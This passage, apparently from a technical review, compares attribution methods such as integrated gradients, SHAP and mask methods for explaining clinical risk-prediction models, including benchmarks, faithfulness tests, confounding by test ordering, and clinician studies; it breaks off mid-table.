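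Part of the disagreement may come from the known answers, which label the whole pattern as important. A network may need only the point where a level shifts, and Baer and colleagues think this happened in some of the datasets. A faithful attribution would then highlight that point and score lower for leaving out the rest of the pattern. A deletion test is more relevant to faithfulness than a comparison with known answers because it tests the model directly, provided that the replacements are realistic and the prediction has room to change. It doesn't show whether the attribution has found the readings that matter medically.

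### Six methods on three clinical tasks

Fan and colleagues ran a broader clinical comparison in 2026, with a random ranking as a control. They used MIMIC-IV data to predict death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They trained three models for each task: a recurrent network called StageNet, a version of StageNet with an added attention layer, and a transformer. They then explained about 1,000 randomly chosen samples with each of six methods.

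The team scored each method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency) and counted how often one method outscored another. Chefer and colleagues' gradient-weighted attention works only for models with attention, so the team included it in six of the nine pairs.

| Method | Beat the random ranking | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
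| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

GIM, a gradient method for language models, is meant to correct for self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a disturbance in an earlier part. DeepLIFT did worse than the random ranking in three cases, all on models with attention, and Fan and colleagues suspect that self-repair is the cause. These results aren't evidence against using DeepLIFT on recurrent networks without attention.

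Gradient-weighted attention did poorly only on the transformer that predicted length of stay. That model was right 24% of the time, compared with about 58% for the other two, and Fan and colleagues blame its poor training for the method's result. But an inaccurate model's predictions still depend on its inputs, and a faithful method should be able to identify which inputs matter.

The counts don't show how large each win was. Fan and colleagues report that integrated gradients was close behind whenever another method came first, so its four losses to gradient-weighted attention matter less than they might seem. The test also removes readings in groups, so opposite effects can cancel out, as in the example with the two strong readings.

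Fan and colleagues estimated that explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality task would take 300 hours with Kernel SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. They call both methods computationally infeasible and advise against them. Kernel SHAP's 300 hours would be a burden when auditing a whole patient population, but this is about 8 seconds per sample, which is acceptable for explaining a single alert. Integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME, and gradient-weighted attention was about 15 times faster than integrated gradients.

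### Stability from one prediction to the next

Clinicians would soon lose confidence in an explanation that changed completely every five minutes. Yadav and Subbian treated such changes as a failure when they compared 14 attribution methods on HiRID, using a small transformer that predicts circulatory failure from only current and past readings. They judged the attribution maps by eye, for two patients.

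Gradient, Shapley and occlusion methods produced the shifting or nearly empty maps described earlier. The temporal version of integrated gradients concentrated on one or two variables, and FIT's scores jumped from one time step to the next. Yadav and Subbian preferred Dynamask and ExtremalMask, whose scores changed gradually and rose before failure began.

The comparison was unequal because the gradient methods produced a separate map for every prediction, while each mask method produced a single map for the entire stay, which can't change between predictions. Scores that rise before the onset make the masks' maps look plausible, but Yadav and Subbian didn't run a deletion test to see whether the model relied on the highlighted readings. They present the work as a guide for people who develop and debug models, not for bedside use.

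One of their observations does bear directly on faithfulness. The model can't use readings taken after the time of a prediction, so a faithful attribution must give them exactly zero, but the occlusion, ablation and permutation maps gave them nonzero scores. Because the correct score for these readings is known even on real data, anyone whose model uses only past readings can run the same check.

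Whether smoothness is evidence of faithfulness depends on the model. Suppose a model responds to the latest rise in lactate:

$$\text{log-odds} = -3 + 2(L_{\text{now}} - L_{\text{before}}),$$

where $L$ is again lactate minus 1. A patient's lactate has been steady at 3, so both values of $L$ are 2. Compared with the reference patient, the latest reading gets +4 and the previous one −4. When the next lactate of 3 arrives, the reading that had +4 gets −4. The lactate and the risk are both unchanged, yet the attribution has reversed its sign, and it is correct each time.

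A smooth attribution map can also be completely wrong. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a reliability score that equals 1 when attributions change perfectly smoothly over time. The reasoning is that the process behind the data usually changes gradually, except at genuine events. That may be true of a patient's physiology, but the model can still respond abruptly. An explanation with the same map for every patient at every hour would also score 1.

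*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) describes a common check of whether attributions depend on the model, which injects random noise into a network's layers and measures how much the attributions for the same input change. If the predictions change but the attributions hardly do, the attributions can't be explaining the model. The check rules out only very poor methods, since an attribution can depend on the model and still rank the readings badly.

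*Modelling EHR timeseries by restricting feature interaction* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2019), a study from Google Health, illustrates how an unstable attribution can reveal something about the model. The study applied integrated gradients to two networks that make predictions from the first 48 hours of a hospital stay. One was an ordinary LSTM that filled gaps by interpolating between measurements. The other, FG-LSTM, processed each variable separately and combined them only after reading the whole sequence. The reference input kept the patient's measurement times but set every value to the population median.

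For one patient, the ordinary network's attributions jumped although the measurements had changed little or not at all. FG-LSTM's attributions for the same record were much smoother. The same attribution method produced both sets, so the difference must lie in the networks. Zhang and colleagues think the ordinary network was too sensitive to combinations of values over short periods. The ordinary network also predicted death slightly less accurately, with a ranking score of 0.856 compared with 0.867 for FG-LSTM.

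The example covers one patient, and Zhang and colleagues chose the four measurements on which the two networks differed most. It still shows why an auditor shouldn't smooth a map before examining it. The jumps may mean that small changes in the record cause large changes in the predicted risk. The auditor can check this by altering the values slightly and rerunning the model.

### How far the verdicts agree

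Yadav and Subbian's preference for masks conflicts with most of the numerical results. The table compares two mask methods with integrated gradients. Higher scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Integrated gradients | Dynamask | ExtremalMask | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers, first dataset (*ShapeX*) | 0.475 | 0.400 | – | 0.742 |
| Comprehensiveness, 10–50% removed (*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*) | 0.051 | 0.016 | – | 0.106 |
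| Comprehensiveness, 20% removed (Jang and colleagues) | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.234 | 0.004 |
| CPD, level of risk (Jang and colleagues) | 0.342 | 0.052 | 0.204 | 0.366 |
| CPD, change in risk (Kim and colleagues) | 0.0134 | 0.0117 | 0.0167 | 0.0239 |

Dynamask performs worse than integrated gradients in four of the five rows. The exception is a test that removes 20% of the readings together, where cancelling effects put integrated gradients at a disadvantage. ExtremalMask is harder to rank. It beats integrated gradients in two of the three tests that include both, one of them by a huge margin. It also came closer to the known answers on a simulated dataset, with a precision of 0.978 compared with 0.918. These results are a reason to include ExtremalMask in a comparison, though its smooth maps are not a reason to choose it.

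A method's ranking can also depend on what is being explained. In Jang and colleagues' test, which explained a single prediction of death and replaced readings with zeros, WinIT scored 0.020, far behind integrated gradients at 0.342. In Kim and colleagues' test, which explained hourly changes in risk and used forward filling, WinIT came second of 15 methods and beat integrated gradients by 19.64 to 13.42 thousandths. A hospital therefore can't assume that the best method for one kind of explanation will be the best for the other.

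The paper's own method comes first in every row except one, which uses a measure the paper rejects. TIMING and SWING come from overlapping teams at the Korean university KAIST and AITRICS, a company in Seoul. These researchers also proposed CPD, CPP and the additions to them, the measures on which TIMING and SWING do best. The argument about cancelling effects is sound regardless, and the researchers also report results that don't favour their methods. For changes over 24 steps, for instance, a variant of SWING without completeness had a CPD of 55.01, compared with 41.07 for SWING. Still, the evidence for both methods would be stronger if another group had tested them with suitable settings on clinical data.

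The benchmark by Fan and colleagues is more credible because none of the six methods was their own. For a neural network, it supports integrated gradients as the default, and gradient-weighted attention if the model has attention layers and the user does not need signed attributions. Kernel SHAP is still an option for models without usable gradients. It beat the random ranking in all nine pairs, but all nine involved neural networks, so a hospital with a tree ensemble would have to run the comparison on its own model, scoring high-risk and low-risk patients separately.

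## Why a faithful attribution can still mislead

If an attribution passes every test of faithfulness, a doctor can be confident that the model responded to the highlighted readings. She can still draw the wrong conclusion, because it is easy to mistake the attribution for an answer to a different question.

Norepinephrine, a drug for shock, illustrates the difference. In a hypothetical hospital, 40% of the patients on the drug die, but without it 60% of that group would die. Of the patients who don't need it, 5% die. A model whose only input is whether a patient is on the drug will learn to predict a 40% risk of death for patients on it and 5% for the others.

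| Question | Answer for a patient on norepinephrine |
|---|---|
| What moved the model's output? | The drug entry, by 35 percentage points compared with a patient not on the drug |
| What would the model predict if the record were different? | 5%, if the drug were missing from the record |
| What would happen to the patient under different treatment? | Without the drug, the risk of death would rise from 40% to 60% |

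An attribution describes only what moved the output. In this example it also gives the right prediction for the altered record, but only because the model has a single input. In the earlier example with a lactate of 3 and a heart rate of 120, each variable gets 2 of the 4 units of log-odds. If the heart rate is brought halfway back to its reference value, to 100, the model's predicted risk falls from 73% to 38%. Subtracting half of the heart rate's 2 units would give 50%. The model's prediction is lower because a slower heart rate also weakens the effect of the lactate.

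Neither figure shows whether a doctor should slow the heart with a drug. The heart may be beating fast to make up for lost blood, so slowing it could harm the patient even as the predicted risk fell. Finding out whether the drug would help requires a trial, or an analysis that accounts for why doctors treated some patients and not others, because more calculations on the model can't answer that question.

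Shapley values with marginal absence are often called "interventional", which adds to the confusion because the intervention is a change to the model's input, not to the patient's treatment. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) lists the belief that such values reveal real-world causes as a common misinterpretation.

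### Tests that someone ordered out of worry

A hospital record contains the staff's reactions to a patient as well as the patient's condition. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how well those reactions predict three-year survival, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 kinds of laboratory test. For 233 of the tests, whether doctors ordered the test was associated with survival, regardless of the result. Patients who had one of these tests ordered were usually less likely to survive. The 22 exceptions included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors tend to order at routine check-ups.

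The white blood cell count shows how far timing can outweigh a result.

| Result | When the test took place | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Too high | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Too low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the previous count | 78.9% |
| Too high | At least a year after the previous count | 95.3% |
| Too low | At least a year after the previous count | 97.4% |

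Doctors seldom order a blood count at 4 am for someone who looks well. The time a test was ordered predicted survival better than its result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either helped. For lactate, the result was the better predictor, although the two together did best.

These figures come from all patients, including those who only visited a clinic, and early-morning tests are much more likely than afternoon ones to come from hospitalized patients. Agniel and colleagues found that this difference explained only part of the effect of the hour. In intensive care, where staff test everyone at night, the hour probably matters less, but how often staff test a patient may still matter a good deal. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and found that the severely ill had five times as many days with laboratory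 results as the healthy. Such differences in testing can be mistaken for biological patterns. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the blood glucose of critically ill patients that later turned out to come partly from more frequent sampling of the sicker patients.

A faithful attribution can mislead when the model relies on the fact that a test was done rather than on its result. A normal result may then have a positive attribution, or a repeated result may gain attribution although its value hasn't changed. If the model receives missingness indicators or the time since the last test, these inputs may rank near the top.

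The remedy is to separate the effect of ordering a test from the effect of its result, which takes three predictions. Suppose the model predicts a risk of 10% without the lactate test, 18% with the test and a typical result, and 20% with the actual result. The order then accounts for 8 percentage points and the result for 2. Because a result can't exist without an order, the order must be added first. A display could show the two contributions on separate lines. The carried-forward reference of Hardt and colleagues keeps the measurement times, so the explanation omits the order's contribution even though it is still part of the predicted risk.

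The 8 points give the doctor who ordered the test no new information, since they reflect her own suspicion. An alert might also prompt more tests, which would raise the predicted risk again. The meaning of an order also depends on local routine. If the hospital starts to measure lactate in every patient every six hours, an order is no longer a sign of worry, but the model will respond to orders as before until someone retrains it.

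Agniel and colleagues advise modelling the process of care explicitly rather than discarding this information, because a test at 4 am reflects a physician's judgement that may appear nowhere else in the record.

### Normal values that point to a treatment

Treatment can also affect what a measurement indicates about risk. Two of the cases that Hardt and colleagues describe, a ventilator volume of 500 ml and an oxygen saturation of 100%, are normal values that were associated with high risk, most likely because both are typical of patients on ventilators. When a normal or reassuring value has a positive attribution, it is therefore worth asking which treatment could have produced it.

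Comparing only patients who receive the same treatment has limited benefit. Doctors choose a ventilator's mode partly based on how ill the patient is, so a comparison of ventilated patients would have to include only those on the same mode, and then perhaps only those on it for the same reason.

The list of permitted variables that Hardt and colleagues used excludes drugs and red cell distribution width, a measure of how much red blood cells vary in size. Predictive models often use this measure, but few clinicians can interpret it. Oxygen saturation is allowed because it is an ordinary vital sign, and the list does not screen individual values, so the reading of 100% was kept.

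A list of excluded inputs can apply to the display or to the model, with different effects. If a hospital hides norepinephrine from the display, the model still uses it, and the visible attributions no longer add up to the prediction, so the display needs a line for the hidden inputs. If the hospital removes the drug from the model's inputs, the model can't distinguish a patient with a normal blood pressure from one who needs norepinephrine to maintain it. It seems better to keep the drug in the model and label it in the explanation as a sign of shock.

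### Credit for values that nobody measured

Gradient and SHAP methods tend to give the current step the most credit, as Yadav and Subbian observed, so the lactate value they highlight will usually be a forward-filled copy. The software can easily detect this if it records which cells contain measurements. The display can then add up the credit given to the copies and show when staff took the original measurement, as in "lactate 3, measured at 06:20".

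Kim and colleagues suggest explaining each change in risk as it happens, so that a new result is credited at the step when it arrives and a later step containing only copies of earlier results gets little credit. Their figure illustrates this idea with a drawn scenario, though, not the output of any method.

The problem is worse when a variable has never been measured. Suppose the patient with a heart rate of 120 has had no lactate test, and the software fills in the population median, say 2. The log-odds are then 2.5 units above those of the reference patient, whose lactate is 1. Integrated gradients attributes 1.5 units to heart rate and 1 to lactate, so 40% of the increase is attributed to a value that was filled in rather than measured.

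In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) defines phantom attribution as the share of all credit, ignoring signs, that goes to absent data. Kamalov took complete data from 307 people with mild cognitive impairment, hid up to four expensive kinds of data, such as brain scans and spinal fluid tests, and predicted who would develop Alzheimer's disease within 36 months. Depending on how the model handled the gaps, phantom attribution averaged 12% to 23%, and it reached 28% to 45% when all four kinds were missing. Of the five strategies for handling gaps, a missingness indicator did best, but none eliminated phantom attribution. The study used single assessments with whole categories of data missing, so the percentages don't carry over to hourly hospital records.

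When software fills in a number for a missing test, crediting that number correctly describes the model's behaviour, because the model did respond to it. Kamalov regards all such credit as unfaithful because an absent test contains no information about the patient, but that only makes the credit a bad account of the evidence.

One remedy is to use the filled-in value as the reference value too. In the example, the reference lactate would be 2 instead of 1. The unmeasured lactate then equals its reference and gets an attribution of zero, and heart rate gets all of the remaining 2 units. The prediction still assumes a lactate of 2, so the display should mark lactate as unmeasured.

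### One measurement under two names

Haemoglobin is the concentration of the oxygen-carrying protein in the blood, and haematocrit is the share of blood volume that red cells occupy. In most people, haematocrit in percent is about three times haemoglobin in grams per decilitre. Hardt and colleagues mention that clinicians prefer to see haemoglobin.

A model's predictions need not reflect that preference. For example, one patient has a haemoglobin of 7 and a haematocrit of 21, and the reference patient has 14 and 42. The four models in the table agree on the prediction for any patient whose haematocrit is exactly three times their haemoglobin, including these two.

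| Change in log-odds per unit | Haemoglobin's attribution | Haematocrit's attribution |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 for haemoglobin | +2.1 | 0 |
| −0.1 for haematocrit | 0 | +2.1 |
| −0.15 for haemoglobin, −0.05 for haematocrit | +1.05 | +1.05 |
| −0.6 for haemoglobin, +0.1 for haematocrit | +4.2 | −2.1 |

Every attribution in the table is faithful to its model, but the model a hospital ends up with may depend on the random numbers used in training. In the last row, the low haematocrit appears to protect the patient.

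In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a theorem about rankings of variables over a whole population. If equally good models rank two related variables in opposite orders, no single ranking can place one above the other while staying faithful to each model and unchanged after retraining. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the order isn't stable. This shows an auditor which differences in a ranking are accidental, but it doesn't explain a hospital's alerts, which come from a single model.

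Splitting the credit by Shapley's rule doesn't remove the arbitrariness. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that adding an exact copy of a variable changes every variable's share, even if the predictions stay the same. Suppose the record in the worked example lists lactate twice, once from the laboratory and once from a bedside analyser, and either value reveals the other. Heart rate adds 1 unit if it enters before both lactates, which happens in a third of all orders, and 3 units otherwise, so its share rises from 2 to 2.33. Each lactate gets 0.83, for a combined share of 1.67 instead of 2. The attribution therefore depends on whether someone chose to count the two lactates as one input or two.

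Near-duplicates with very different attributions, or with opposite signs, suggest that this has happened. Retraining the model a few times and comparing the results will confirm it. The simplest remedy is to treat the duplicates as one unit from the start. In the table above, the total for haemoglobin and haematocrit is 2.1 in every row. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports this step with a theoretical argument that attributions to single variables can't represent even some very simple functions of one group of correlated variables, while attributions to groups can. Anokhina and colleagues grouped correlated cells before running a deletion test because removing only one of two near-duplicates creates an unrealistic record and leaves the information in the other.

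Kumar and colleagues discuss another proposal, which is to average only over orders in which causes enter before their effects. If one variable fully determines another, the cause then gets all the credit, because adding the effect afterwards changes nothing. This works only as well as we know which variable is the cause, and that question hardly makes sense for haemoglobin and haematocrit, which are two measures of the same blood.

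### When the sign points the wrong way

A positive attribution can mislead readers because lowering the reading does not always lower the predicted risk. Suppose a model's predicted risk is 0.1 at a heart rate of 80, climbs steadily to 0.5 at 120, and falls to 0.3 at 140. A model could learn such a peak if staff immediately treat patients with the most extreme rates. For a patient with a heart rate of 140, completeness gives heart rate an attribution of +0.2 relative to a baseline of 80, but lowering the rate to 120 would raise the predicted risk to 0.5.

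Yet raising the heart rate slightly lowers the predicted risk, and lowering it to 120 raises the risk to 0.5. The heart rate must fall below 100 before the predicted risk drops below 0.3. The gradient at 140 is −0.01 per beat, the opposite sign to the attribution. Both numbers are correct, because the attribution compares 140 with 80, whereas the gradient describes small changes around 140. If the predicted risk kept falling and reached 0.1 at 160, a patient with that heart rate would get an attribution of zero even though the model is highly sensitive to heart rate.

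With several variables, even a plot of many attributions can point the wrong way. Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a model to predict heart disease. Her patient is 43 and has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. A plot of age against its SHAP value for many patients shows values rising with age, reaching about zero at 53. The doctor might draw three conclusions:

- Similar patients have similar SHAP values for age.
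- This patient would have a higher predicted risk at 53.
- In general, the model's predicted risk rises with age.

Patients of nearly the same age can have SHAP values with opposite signs, and the plotted SHAP values can rise with age while a patient's own prediction falls. The paper gives an example of each.

A small invented model shows how this can happen. Let $A$ be the number of decades above 40, and let $G$ be 1 if exercise brings on chest pain and 0 otherwise. Relative to a 40-year-old without such pain, the log-odds change by

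$$A + 2G - 1.5AG.$$

The table gives the Shapley values for a patient with chest pain at two ages.

| Age | Attribution of age | Attribution of chest pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Age's attribution increases while the prediction falls, because the attribution for chest pain drops by more than age's increases. A plot of age's attribution alone does not show that drop.

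The second and third conclusions are safe if the model is additive, meaning that it sums up separate functions of each variable. Few models are additive everywhere, but many may be nearly so for patients who resemble each other. Günther and colleagues therefore propose explanation cards, on which the provider of an explanation states what a reader may conclude from it. For SHAP, the procedure is roughly this:

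1. Take the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data and the region they span.
2. Plot the neighbours' SHAP values for a variable such as age, and fit a curve through them.
3. Vary the age of each neighbour, keep everything else fixed, and record how the prediction changes.
4. Draw the largest and smallest of these changes as two lines around the curve.

The doctor can use the curve to judge how the prediction would respond to a different age if the lines are close together, but the card carries a warning against this if they are far apart.

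The paper develops the cards for ordinary tables of data, and they would be harder to use on a long patient record. One of its theorems guarantees that a model is close to additive in a region if each SHAP value there depends almost only on its own variable. With $d$ variables and an unexplained variance of at most $\varepsilon$ in each SHAP value, the mean squared error of the additive approximation is at most $d^2\varepsilon$. For 1,440 cells, $d^2$ is about two million, which makes the guarantee of little use, but for ten whole variables it is only 100. The lines in step 4 don't rely on this theorem, but combining cells before making a card would still be sensible.

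Cards make the provider, rather than the doctor, responsible for interpretation. Günther and colleagues argue that this could help providers comply with the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, this requirement applies from August 2028.

### Do Shapley values measure importance at all?

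Some critics object to using Shapley values as a measure of importance at all. Kumar and colleagues object, among other things, to marginal absence, because it makes the attribution depend partly on predictions for patients who couldn't exist. They cite a 2020 experiment in which Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated illegally on real records but behaved differently on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates, and so appeared fair. A hospital that audits a vendor's model with Kernel SHAP can't rule out such behavior from the SHAP values alone.

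Conditional absence is the usual remedy because it keeps the records realistic, but there is little evidence that it improves attributions. In the grouped deletion test by Anokhina and colleagues on patients with a liver disease, the conditional and marginal versions tied for one survival network (0.0674 each), and the marginal version did slightly better for the other (0.0262 to 0.0247). The test itself replaced removed values marginally, which may have favoured the marginal version.

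Another objection is that Shapley values are uninformative for models that multiply their inputs. If the inputs are independent and average zero, each gets the same share of the product, whatever its value. In the worked example, the product term $0.5LH$ contributes 1 unit for a patient with a lactate of 5 and a heart rate of 90. Each variable gets half of that unit, although the heart rate is barely raised.

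I think the even split is a defensible account of the difference from the reference patient, because returning either variable to its reference value removes the whole unit.

The attribution does not show what would change the prediction. A further rise of 20 heartbeats per minute would add 2 units through this term, while a further rise of 1 mmol/L in lactate would add only 0.25.

Kumar and colleagues also question the comparison with the average prediction. People usually ask why something happened instead of what they expected, and there may be no patient whose risk equals the average. For hospital alerts, the analyst can answer this objection by using the patient's own record from when the clinician last looked at it as the comparison, which a doctor would recognise.

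A later criticism uses a logical definition of relevance. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), an input is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of values that guarantees the prediction by itself. Suppose an alert fires if lactate is high or blood pressure is low, and each is true of half of all patients, independently. If a patient has high lactate and normal blood pressure, the lactate alone guarantees the alert, so blood pressure is irrelevant in this sense. But its Shapley value is −0.125, and lactate's is +0.375.

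The negative value is reasonable if the question is how this patient differs from the average one, because a normal blood pressure makes an alert less likely before the lactate is known. The two sides define importance differently. Two further results are harder to dismiss. The same paper shows that a relevant input can get a Shapley value of zero, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, an irrelevant input can rank above a relevant one. An auditor who wants to know which readings were enough to trigger an alert should test that directly.

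### An impossibility theorem

The problem with signs isn't confined to Shapley values. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that it affects every attribution method with two common properties, including integrated gradients. Their theorem has three main premises:

- **Completeness.** The comparison can be with a single reference record or with the average prediction for a set of comparison data.
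- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions of each reading, a reading's attribution depends only on its own function.
- **A rich class of models.** Whatever behaviour one specifies close to the patient's value, the class contains models that behave that way there and consist of simple straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

The comparison data must also include values outside the neighbourhood in question. Now suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the prediction rises or falls when the reading goes up slightly. Let $p$ be the chance of a correct answer when it rises, and $q$ the chance when it falls, each for the least favourable model in the class. The theorem states that

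$$p + q \le 1.$$

A coin toss achieves $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, so no way of interpreting the attribution can guarantee a better result. The same holds for other pairs of model behaviours, such as responding to small changes in a measurement and ignoring them.

Three models that use only lactate show why. The patient's lactate is 3 and the reference value is 1.

| Log-odds as lactate increases | At 1 | At 3 | Just above 3 | Attribution |
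|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in a straight line | −3 | −1 | Rising | +2 |
| Rise to −0.5 at 2.5, then fall | −3 | −1 | Falling | +2 |
| Fall to −1.5 at 2.5, then rise | −1 | −1 | Rising | 0 |

The first two models respond to a higher lactate in opposite ways, but completeness requires lactate to have the same attribution in both. The first and third models are identical for lactate values of 2.5 and above, yet their attributions differ. Linearity extends the argument to full records, because functions of other readings can be added without changing lactate's attribution. The general proof similarly keeps the model's behaviour near the patient fixed and changes it elsewhere to give the attribution any desired value.

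A guarantee has to hold even for the least favourable model, and attributions may be much more reliable for a trained hospital model, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, the attribution had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models. They then trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and compared the attributions with how the networks' outputs changed when one input changed by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. None of the datasets were hospital time series, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

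The attributions can be correct even though the theorem holds. In the table, +2 accurately describes how the prediction at 3 differs from the prediction at 1, but we can't infer from that difference how the model responds near 3. The theorem doesn't cover TIMING and the mask methods because they lack completeness, but that isn't evidence that they support the inference.

There are also exceptions. If the model is linear, all the common methods recover its behaviour exactly. The plain gradient correctly describes how the predicted risk responds to a sufficiently small change in a reading, though it is a flawed measure of how much that reading contributed.

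### Asking the model directly

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the altered record. Four predictions give the doctor a useful idea of how the prediction depends on lactate for the patient with a heart rate of 120.

| Lactate (mmol/L) | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 3 (actual) | 73% |
| 4 | 92% |

A table like this needs no completeness and no division of credit, and it would have revealed the peak in the heart-rate example. It can still miss a narrow jump between the chosen values. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many predictions it takes to find a change. If the output can't change by more than $L$ per unit of the reading, then $n$ random trials within a distance $\delta$ detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least

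$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials are enough for 92%. Searching combinations of readings takes far more trials, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For ten inputs, the paper's estimate is roughly 20,000 predictions.

The person asking must also specify the change. If a lactate result fills 24 cells, all of them must change together. If diastolic pressure changes, mean blood pressure should change too, or the record becomes unrealistic. When a test result changes, the record should still show that the test was done, unless the question is what the model would have predicted if nobody had ordered the test.

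The same approach can help choose the next test. Kamalov had language models turn attributions into written reports, some of which stated whether a missing test would change the prediction. Only 27% to 41% of these statements were correct. When the software checked the statements against the prediction model and had the reports revised, accuracy rose to 69% for freely available language models and 99.9% for a proprietary one. Kamalov could score the statements because he had the missing test results and had deliberately hidden them. When a hospital is deciding whether to order a test, the result doesn't exist yet, so it would have to run the prediction model on a range of plausible results and see whether any of them changes the prediction enough to matter.

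## Whether clinicians can rely on these explanations

Experts may agree that the readings in an explanation are worrying, and clinicians may like having the explanation, even if it doesn't improve anyone's decisions. Expert agreement, clinician satisfaction and better decisions each need a different kind of study. Better decisions are the hardest to demonstrate, because a good test has to include cases where the model is wrong and clinicians need to notice the error.

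### Expert ratings of the highlighted readings

Hardt and colleagues ran an early test of explanations for a rise in predicted risk. One intensive care doctor and two medical students jointly rated 40 alerts. For each alert, they could read the patient's chart up to the end of rounds. They then saw, in random order, the three new results that each competing method had selected. They judged how likely each result was to mean that the patient had got worse, rating more than 800 results in total.

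Raters scored each result from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct. Under the instructions, a lactate that rises from 1.4 to 3 should get a 5, while a breathing rate of 32 should get only a 4, because staff record breathing rates inconsistently and the figure could be an error. Precision, in the middle column, is the share of a method's selections that raters scored 4 or 5.

| Method | Death: precision of top three readings (95% interval) | Kidney injury: precision of top reading |
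|---|---|---|
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.57 (0.47–0.68) | 0.55 |
| Odds ratio, new readings only | 0.52 (0.42–0.62) | 0.53 |
| Odds ratio minus its earlier maximum | 0.52 (0.39–0.63) | 0.40 |
| Rothman index minus its earlier maximum | 0.52 (0.42–0.63) | 0.44 |
| Smoothed time derivatives | 0.40 (0.30–0.50) | 0.47 |
| Attention, new readings only | 0.33 (0.23–0.43) | 0.30 |
| Plain gradients, new readings only | 0.31 (0.23–0.39) | 0.52 |
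| Random choice | 0.24 (0.16–0.33) | 0.10 |

Temporal integrated gradients, which compares the record with one in which nothing has changed since rounds, ranked first. But its interval overlaps heavily with those of the odds ratios and the Rothman index, so 40 alerts are too few to tell the three apart. Attention and plain gradients were not clearly better than random choice. Even for the top-ranked method, the raters did not accept an average of 1.3 of the three readings listed.

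The odds ratio was rated well even though it doesn't depend on the risk model. If it convinces the raters about as often as a method that uses a model's gradients, their approval is not evidence that an explanation reflects the model. The gradients also came from a different model than the one that triggered the alerts.

The scoring also penalises faithful explanations of false alerts. If a harmless change triggers an alert for a patient who is doing well, a faithful method highlights that change, and the raters reject the explanation. A method that always picks the most alarming value in the record would score better, although it would make the false alert harder to recognise. Hardt and colleagues left it to future work to find out whether explanations help clinicians identify false alerts.

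The last column of the table comes from a task with a known answer. The models had to recognise acute kidney injury, defined as a rise in creatinine of at least 0.3 mg/dl within 48 hours or a very low urine output for six hours. (Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood.) An explanation was correct if the reading it ranked highest was any recent creatinine or urine value. Temporal integrated gradients again scored highest, but on a test of 100 patients it beat the best odds ratio by only two patients and plain gradients by three. Plain gradients had been close to chance on the mortality alerts, which suggests that the ranking of the methods depends a good deal on the task.

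An incorrect answer in this test may still be faithful, because the network could have recognised the injury from urea, another waste product that tends to rise with creatinine and was on the list of permitted tests.

### What clinicians like to see

Clinicians ask why a score has changed. In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2022), a physician wanted to see "the vital signs or the whatever that is making the score change". Another asked how far back the model's input data goes.

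In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of explanation for an LSTM they trained on 284,302 hospital admissions in Chicago to predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. They made five high-risk cases by slightly altering real records. Of the 62 nurses and physicians who started their survey, 39 completed it.

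For each case, participants looked at a table of the patient's values over time and ranked the five variables that they thought best indicated the high risk. They then saw three explanations in random order and could revise their ranking after each one:

- An attribution from integrated gradients, with a line chart for each variable and a bar at each time point to show its importance.
- A counterfactual, which replaced the histories of a few variables with those of another patient until the predicted risk was no longer in the top 5%.
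- A rule, such as a lactate above 1.4 at 20.4 hours together with a heart rate above 92 at 25.8 hours, that almost always keeps the risk in the top 5% whatever the other values are.

In the first three rows of the table, participants rated their agreement from −2 to +2.

| Average per explanation | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
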